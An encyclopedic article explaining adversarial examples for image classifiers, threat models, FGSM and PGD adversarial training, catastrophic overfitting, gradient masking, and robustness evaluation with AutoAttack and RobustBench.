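# Adversarial Training and Certified Robustness, and Whether Robust Models Are Easier to Understand

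## Adversarial examples and what counts as a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which are photographs, a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) labels them differently. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for text, speech and malware detectors. Most work on defences has focused on two kinds. Adversarial training trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given input.

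Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took randomly chosen photographs and searched for the smallest change to each that would make AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, output a label they had chosen. The changes were too faint to notice, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture they displayed an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

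Small changes chosen to mislead a network can cause far more errors than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The altered digits also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them. With changes of 0.1, digits altered against one network caused a 43% error rate in a second network trained on a separate half of the data, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size.

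Adversarial examples were studied before they had that name. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. People were surprised in 2013 to find that networks with excellent test scores failed on changes nobody could see.

A classifier f takes a list x of n numbers, the intensities of the pixels, and returns one of k labels. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has three intensities per pixel, so n = 3,072. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier gives the true label y a lower probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the input, which consists of 3,072 numbers, each the rate at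 which the loss rises as one intensity rises. Changing the picture along that gradient makes it harder for this particular network to classify. Szegedy and colleagues defined their search as the problem of finding the smallest change r for which f(x + r) equals the chosen wrong label and every intensity of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network with a reasonable amount of computation, so they used an approximation.

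### What the attacker may do and know

Testing a defence requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make, with a numerical limit on what counts as "slightly". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for instance, only wants a malicious program to be labelled harmless.

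For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image in which no intensity differs from the original by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Intensities in an 8-bit image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move all 3,072 intensities in a 32×32 colour image up or down by at most 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. Changing every intensity by the full 8 steps produces an image at an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74, from the original. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead turn one black pixel white, a change with an ℓ2 distance of √3, or 1.73.

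Neither norm matches what people notice. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) note that ℓ∞ gives a change to the top left pixel the same size as that change made to every pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that these threat models are highly limited but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who has more freedom. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) argue that the field's usual assumptions have encouraged attacks that map poorly to real situations, where a model is one small component of a larger system with other protections around it. This criticism bears on how dangerous adversarial examples are in practice, but it matters less to someone who uses attacks to measure what a network has learned.

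The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. White-box attackers know it in full, while black-box attackers know little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers test against the white-box case, though it is often unrealistic, because it is the worst case. They also follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers drawn for each input, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which presents successful attacks on seven defences, requires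 any convincing threat model to assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed a simpler explanation, which a linear classifier illustrates. The classifier computes a score w·x by multiplying each intensity by a weight and adding the results, so a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no intensity may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score most by changing each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of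 intensities.

Suppose a score depends on 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 8/255. Each change shifts the score by at most about 0.0003. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the shifts go in the same direction, they add up to 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the typical total would be 0.017, about 55 times smaller. That would explain how a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a faint change in the right direction.

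Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same recipe to deep networks, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it in many smaller steps. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they moved every intensity by 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On the linear account, adversarial examples carry over from one network to another because networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

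Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing. They replied that the score w·x grows with the number of inputs just as the shift w·η does, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making either classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the noise no weight and weighted the right half evenly, so the only efficient way to change its answer was to change the shade of the whole right half, which anyone would see.

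As the numbers above show, the disagreement depends on how the weights line up with real images. If all 3,072 weights had the same sign, a mid-grey image would score about 15, and a shift of 0.96 would hardly matter. If the signs bore no relation to the image, the score would typically be near 0.3, and the shift would outweigh it. So high dimension is not enough by itself. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from this alignment. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and a classifier's boundary can tilt until it runs very close to that region, along directions in which the data barely vary. The tilt hardly reduces ordinary accuracy, but it leaves every image close to the wrong side of the boundary. They showed this for linear classifiers; for deep networks it remains a possible explanation.

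Later measurements challenged the assumption that deep networks behave linearly near an input. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, max(0, x), which makes them piecewise linear. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) gave an algorithm that finds every boundary between regions along a straight line. They ran it on the line from a test image to its FGSM example. The line crossed many regions, whereas under the strict linear explanation both ends should lie in one. It also tended to cross more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction. In one comparison, the median for normally trained networks was 1.36 times as many, although about a quarter of the images showed no excess.

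A network could have many linear regions along a line and still have nearly the same slope in all of them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the slopes. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. This contradicts the claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear around their inputs. The argument that many small aligned changes add up still holds, since a step in the gradient's direction can raise the loss even where the slope keeps changing. Surprisingly, networks trained to be robust were more linear, with up to five times fewer regions along the same line. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether this linearity causes the robustness or only accompanies it.

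### What a failed attack proves

Anyone who proposes a defence claims that no adversarial example exists within the budget. A failed search for one is weak evidence, because the search may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack guided by gradients searches far better than random tests, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The most common is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The attacker can then craft examples on a similar undefended network and use them against the defended one, or estimate a usable gradient from the model's outputs.

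In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be incorrect. They mainly call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the specific defence after studying how it works. They also list signs of a broken evaluation. One is that accuracy doesn't fall as the attacker's budget grows, or stays above chance when the budget is very large. Another is that an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them, which means something is masking the gradients. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a direct test, in which the evaluator plants an adversarial example within the budget and checks whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses it, the attack is too weak to support any conclusion.

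Three measures of accuracy follow from this. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Since a better attack might break more of them, robust accuracy can only overestimate the truth. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every allowed change. Proof methods miss some inputs that are in fact safe, so this figure can only underestimate. True robustness lies between the two:

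certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best available attack causes errors on 350 of these, and a proof guarantees that no allowed perturbation can cause an error on 300 others. The model's robust accuracy as measured by the attack is 50%, and its certified accuracy is 30%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, because the remaining 200 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof. Stronger attacks or tighter proofs can narrow this range.

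The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues already included a crude form of proof. They computed an upper bound on how far each of AlexNet's eight main layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the product of these bounds is small, no small change to the input can move the output far, so adversarial examples cannot exist. A large product is inconclusive, because the network may stretch distances much less than the bounds allow. AlexNet's bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, which is far too loose to certify anything. Even a tight certificate covers only the particular images checked, at the stated budget, as Carlini and colleagues note.

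### Robustness and transparency

Some researchers also claim that robust models are more transparent, meaning that it is easier for people to understand correctly what they compute and why. They reason that to resist small perturbations, a model has to give up non-robust features (patterns that predict the label on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse) and rely on features that people recognise.

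Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early hint that robust models may be easier to understand. They looked at pictures of the weights of an adversarially trained digit classifier and judged them "significantly more localized and interpretable". Szegedy and colleagues had reported that single units in ordinary networks were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. One later proposal links units that are hard to interpret to adversarial weakness through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

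A certificate guarantees something about a model's outputs but does not explain how the model produces them. For example, a classifier might sort X-rays by a bright stamp that one hospital prints in the corner. No change of 8/255 per pixel can erase the stamp, so it might well be possible to prove the classifier robust on every image in the test set, and a doctor who read the proof would learn nothing about the stamp.

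## Adversarial training: from one gradient step to many

Adversarial training runs an attack before each update of a network's parameters, altering a batch of training images so that the current network tends to misclassify them. Training time therefore depends largely on the attack's speed. Szegedy and colleagues tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, but their method of finding those examples was too slow for extensive experiments.

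### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is fast because it treats the loss as a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x. For a small change η to the input,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ.

This is the same problem as raising a linear classifier's score, with g in place of the weights, so the best change under an ℓ∞ budget is

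η = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Computing g takes one gradient pass, meaning one run of the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get its derivatives.

For a deep network this is only an approximation, but for logistic regression the step is exactly the worst case. Logistic regression gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where the labels are +1 and −1. Its loss is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. Changing xᵢ by ε in the worse direction lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. If the attacker does this to every input, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, and the adversarial loss is

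log(1 + e^−(m − ε‖w‖₁)).

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with y multiplying the ε‖w‖₁ term as well, which is right only for y = +1.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (0.6, 0.2), whose label is y = +1, a score of 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.2 lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.4). The score falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to 0.4, and the logistic loss rises from 0.31 to 0.51. The attacker would need ε above 1/3 to change the predicted label.

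With a learning rate of 1, a single training step on the clean input in this example moves the weights from (2, −1) to (2.16, −0.95), while a step on the altered input moves them to (2.16, −0.84). The first weight changes by the same amount in both cases, but the second, which works against the correct label here, shrinks three times as much with the altered input. The worst-case score is 0.53 after the step on the altered input and 0.49 after the step on the clean one.

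The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. In adversarial training the term is part of the margin, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, whereas weight decay keeps penalizing the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied weight decay to the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%. Adversarial training of the same kind of network worked well with ε = 0.25.

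For deep networks they gave the clean and altered inputs equal weight:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(g)).

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the FGSM examples were recomputed throughout training, so the attack always targeted the current parameters. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified one, its mean confidence in the wrong label was still 81.4%. Training instead with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%.

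Adversarial training also reduced test error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one network. A larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs. On this easy task, adversarial training acted as a regularizer, a constraint that helps a model generalize.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network with the same one-step attack they used in the test that gave 17.9%, so that result does not show how the network would fare against a better attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran such a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a large network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but 0.0%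 of the examples from an attack with seven smaller steps.

The altered images were easier to classify than the originals, which is suspicious. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label and always produces the same narrow kind of perturbation, in which almost every intensity moves by exactly ε. The network can therefore learn to recognise the label from the perturbation, which is called label leaking. Training also changes the gradients the attack relies on. The parameters can settle where the loss curves so sharply near each image that a single large step goes in a useless direction, which is a form of gradient masking. The problem is less severe when ε is small, because the loss is often close to linear over the whole perturbation budget and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as a longer search.

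Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could label 70% of the resulting images correctly.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve, and treated attacks and training methods as ways of approximating it. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and S for the set of changes the threat model allows. The goal is

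min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, while the trainer's outer minimisation looks for parameters that keep even that loss low. If the true maximum were small for every example, no allowed change could cause an error. FGSM solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear in δ.

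Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more carefully. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting just means clipping each intensity. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale of 0 to 255. An intensity of 100 may therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a loss that curves.

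One pass of the training loop then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, move every intensity by α in the direction of its sign, and clip. Repeat this K times with the network's parameters held fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the final altered images with their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
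5. Update the parameters, discard the altered images, and take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues trained only on the altered images. They also saw no benefit in running PGD from several starting points for each batch, since every image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### Why the gradient at the worst case, and where the argument fails

The parameter update in this loop holds each perturbation fixed, although the worst perturbation shifts whenever the parameters change. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed changes. If L has a continuous gradient in θ, and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

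∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Near θ, the worst-case loss and the loss at δ* agree to first order, so the trainer can ignore how δ* shifts as θ changes. In logistic regression, for example, differentiating the adversarial loss with respect to w gives the same step as treating (0.4, 0.4) as an ordinary training input.

Deep networks violate each of these conditions. Networks with ReLU units have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the parameter space, so training will not land on them in practice. PGD also finds only local maxima. They reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, though this is a much weaker guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states a version of the theorem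 for networks with kinks. This version still requires at least one truly optimal perturbation. The paper also gives an example in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, although Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that it always does. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along this direction raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

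To see how, suppose the model has two parameters, a and b, and the attacker has two options, with losses a + 2b and a − 2b. The losses tie at b = 0. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a training step of size s against it lowers a by s and b by 2s. The first loss drops by 5s, but the second rises by 3s, so the attacker switches to the second. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 0), and a step against that lowers both losses by s. The proof of the corollary shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way lowers it. This is true of smooth functions but can fail where two maximisers tie.

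Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the error. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as computing gradients for several adversarial examples of the same input and looking for the weighted combination that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD training gave better results for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. The mathematical objection is correct, but nobody has shown that the error does much harm in the networks people usually train.

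### How good the search is

To check whether PGD tends to miss the worst perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended in many different places, typically about as far apart as two random points within the budget, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much worse perturbations than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

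The study suggests that another run of PGD is unlikely to find a much higher loss on those images. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out isolated maxima that gradient steps rarely reach. Accuracy can also fall with more runs even when their losses are similar, because an attack succeeds on an image if any run crosses the decision boundary. On their MNIST network, accuracy against 40-step PGD was 93.2% with a single start and 90.4% with 20 starts.

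The lowest worst-case loss a network can reach depends on its size. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of radius ε around the data points rather than just the points themselves, which can take a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

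"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, their clean accuracies were 92.7% and 95.2%. After PGD training, the standard network classified 79.4% of clean images correctly and 43.7% under a 20-step attack, while the wide one reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The extra width recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but added only about two points of robust accuracy.

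Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network, trained with 40 attack steps per image at ε = 0.3, was 98.8% accurate on clean digits. Their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. With ordinary training, the same architecture was 6.4% accurate against the single-step FGSM attack. Their wide CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate against PGD, compared with 3.5% for the same architecture with ordinary training. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Later methods have raised it considerably, including TRADES, which explicitly weights clean and robust accuracy.

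Part of the gap between the two datasets comes from how simple MNIST is. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network had learned to use this. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(ax − c) for some constants a and c, which sets dark pixels to zero and so erases small changes to them. This method doesn't carry over to photographs, whose pixel intensities vary continuously. Even on MNIST, the filters alone were not enough. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack caused an error on every test image.

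### What it costs, and cheaper versions

Ordinary training takes one gradient pass per batch. PGD training with K steps takes K passes for the attack and one more for the parameter update, so the seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and the 40-step MNIST recipe about 41 times as much. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimated in *Fast is better than free* that the original CIFAR-10 recipe would take 4,966 minutes, or nearly 83 hours, on their hardware.

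In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which saves passes by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the model's parameters. A backward pass can yield gradients with respect to both the input and the parameters, but PGD training uses only the input gradient during its attack. Free training processes each batch several times in a row, making both updates each time, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch.

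Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM with one change, starting each attack at a random point within the budget. They then took a single step of size 1.25ε and clipped the result. This takes two passes per batch. They also sped up all the methods with general techniques, mainly lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table gives the training needed to reach 45% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the free method's repeats of each batch count towards its number of epochs.

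| Training method (Wong and colleagues) | Gradient passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repeats of each batch | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

Time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes over the data, with a ratio of 8.0 to 1 to 1.9 for PGD, the free method and FGSM. PGD and the free method take the same total time because each needs 80 passes, whereas FGSM needs 30. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM training took 12 hours and the free method took 52. Both reached about 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255.

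Wong and colleagues' best run of FGSM training with a random start reached 46.1%, about the same as the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training on a different network. Wong and colleagues concluded that the two methods are equally effective, but in their own experiments PGD training reached 50.7% with the same speed-ups and a longer run. They have better evidence that the robustness is genuine. On small MNIST networks, an exact verification method, which doesn't depend on any attack, confirmed that 96.8% of test digits were safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

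### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training with a random start works only within a narrow range of settings. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wong and colleagues, a step of 10/255 gave 46.1% accuracy against PGD. Raising the step to 16/255 gave 0.00%, and so did starting from the unaltered image. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. Training often progresses normally for a long time before accuracy against PGD drops to zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against the training attack stays high.

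They suspected that the failing settings produced too narrow a range of perturbations. With a step of 16/255 and a budget of 8/255, clipping pushes every pixel intensity to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the network never trains on anything in between. When they monitored PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopped before the collapse, they got a model with 40.4% robust accuracy but only 71% clean accuracy.

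Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved its parameters every few dozen batches. Measured once per epoch, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% without warning. The more frequent checkpoints show that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the FGSM step drifted away from the direction PGD would take. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

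In one stretch of 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. By the end, the FGSM step did almost nothing, so the network was effectively training on clean images. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step version of PGD rose to 86%, so that test did not detect the collapse.

Pan also tracked a running average of the parameters, in which each update counts for 0.05%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% through the collapse. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, yet robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, gradient descent does little to bring the parameters back once they drift.

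Other researchers look for the cause in the altered images. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, the FGSM step starts to lower the loss on a few training examples when it should raise it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this comparison, the training perturbation is the trigger, an idea close to the older one of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, which describes how the parameters move and why training fails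 to correct them, but none of them yet predicts which runs will collapse.

*SORA* (2026) groups earlier repairs by strategy, including random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. Others penalise differences between the network's gradients at neighbouring points, or large differences between its outputs for the clean and altered image. The thesis on abnormal examples proposes penalising those examples directly and reports that this eliminates the collapse.

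For years it was hard to tell which of these worked best, because their developers tested them on different networks with different training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reran about twenty methods on the same network with the same data, three times each. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard, fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged parameters reached 50.5% robust accuracy in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a one-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so confirmation from an independent group would be useful.

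The ranking of methods depended on the attack used to test them. LIET scored 56.0% against 50-step PGD and PGD training scored 54.2%, but PGD training scored higher against AutoAttack. AutoAttack also lowered accuracy by several points more than PGD on both networks, which is evidence against the strong form of the conjecture that no attack would do much better than PGD. Stability also varied between methods. FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs. NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, a variant of the penalty on abnormal examples averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have failed almost completely.

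Pan's own fix follows from the finding about averaged parameters. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy against PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value, the trainer replaces the current parameters with their running average and continues training. Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training, and took about half the time.

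Pan calculates that a true collapse rate as high as 53% could still produce no collapses in four runs. Three of the four never triggered the reset, so the direct evidence for it on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the other run, which reset three times and finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, that run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. The check would have missed one further collapse, in which accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

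## How well adversarial training works, and what limits it

Many reported figures for robust accuracy have been high because the attacks used to measure them were weak, not because the models were robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up.

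### How defences hide their gradients

Some of the seven defences passed the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding each intensity to a few levels. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation forwards but used the derivative of a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Other defences made random changes on every run, which made a single gradient mostly noise, so they averaged the gradients from many runs. When a defence fed the image through a long repeated computation that made the gradient vanish or explode, they searched over the outputs of that computation instead of its inputs.

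A network can also mask its gradients without any unusual component. Its last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits for an image are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, softmax gives that class a probability of 0.87, and the loss has a gradient of −0.13 with respect to its logit. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it reduces the combined probability of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples, even though they all still exist.

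### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks are the most convincing test, but they take a lot of work and differ from one evaluator to the next. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, avoids both problems because its four attacks are always the same and need no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One raises the usual loss, and the other raises the difference-of-logits ratio

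−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For the logits 5, 3 and 1 this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying them by 100, so rescaling cannot hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

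Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten points, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. In a late 2020 version of RobustBench, four published defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% had robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, and an undefended network scored 0.00%. Another defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, scored 18.5%, and later work found that it masked gradients.

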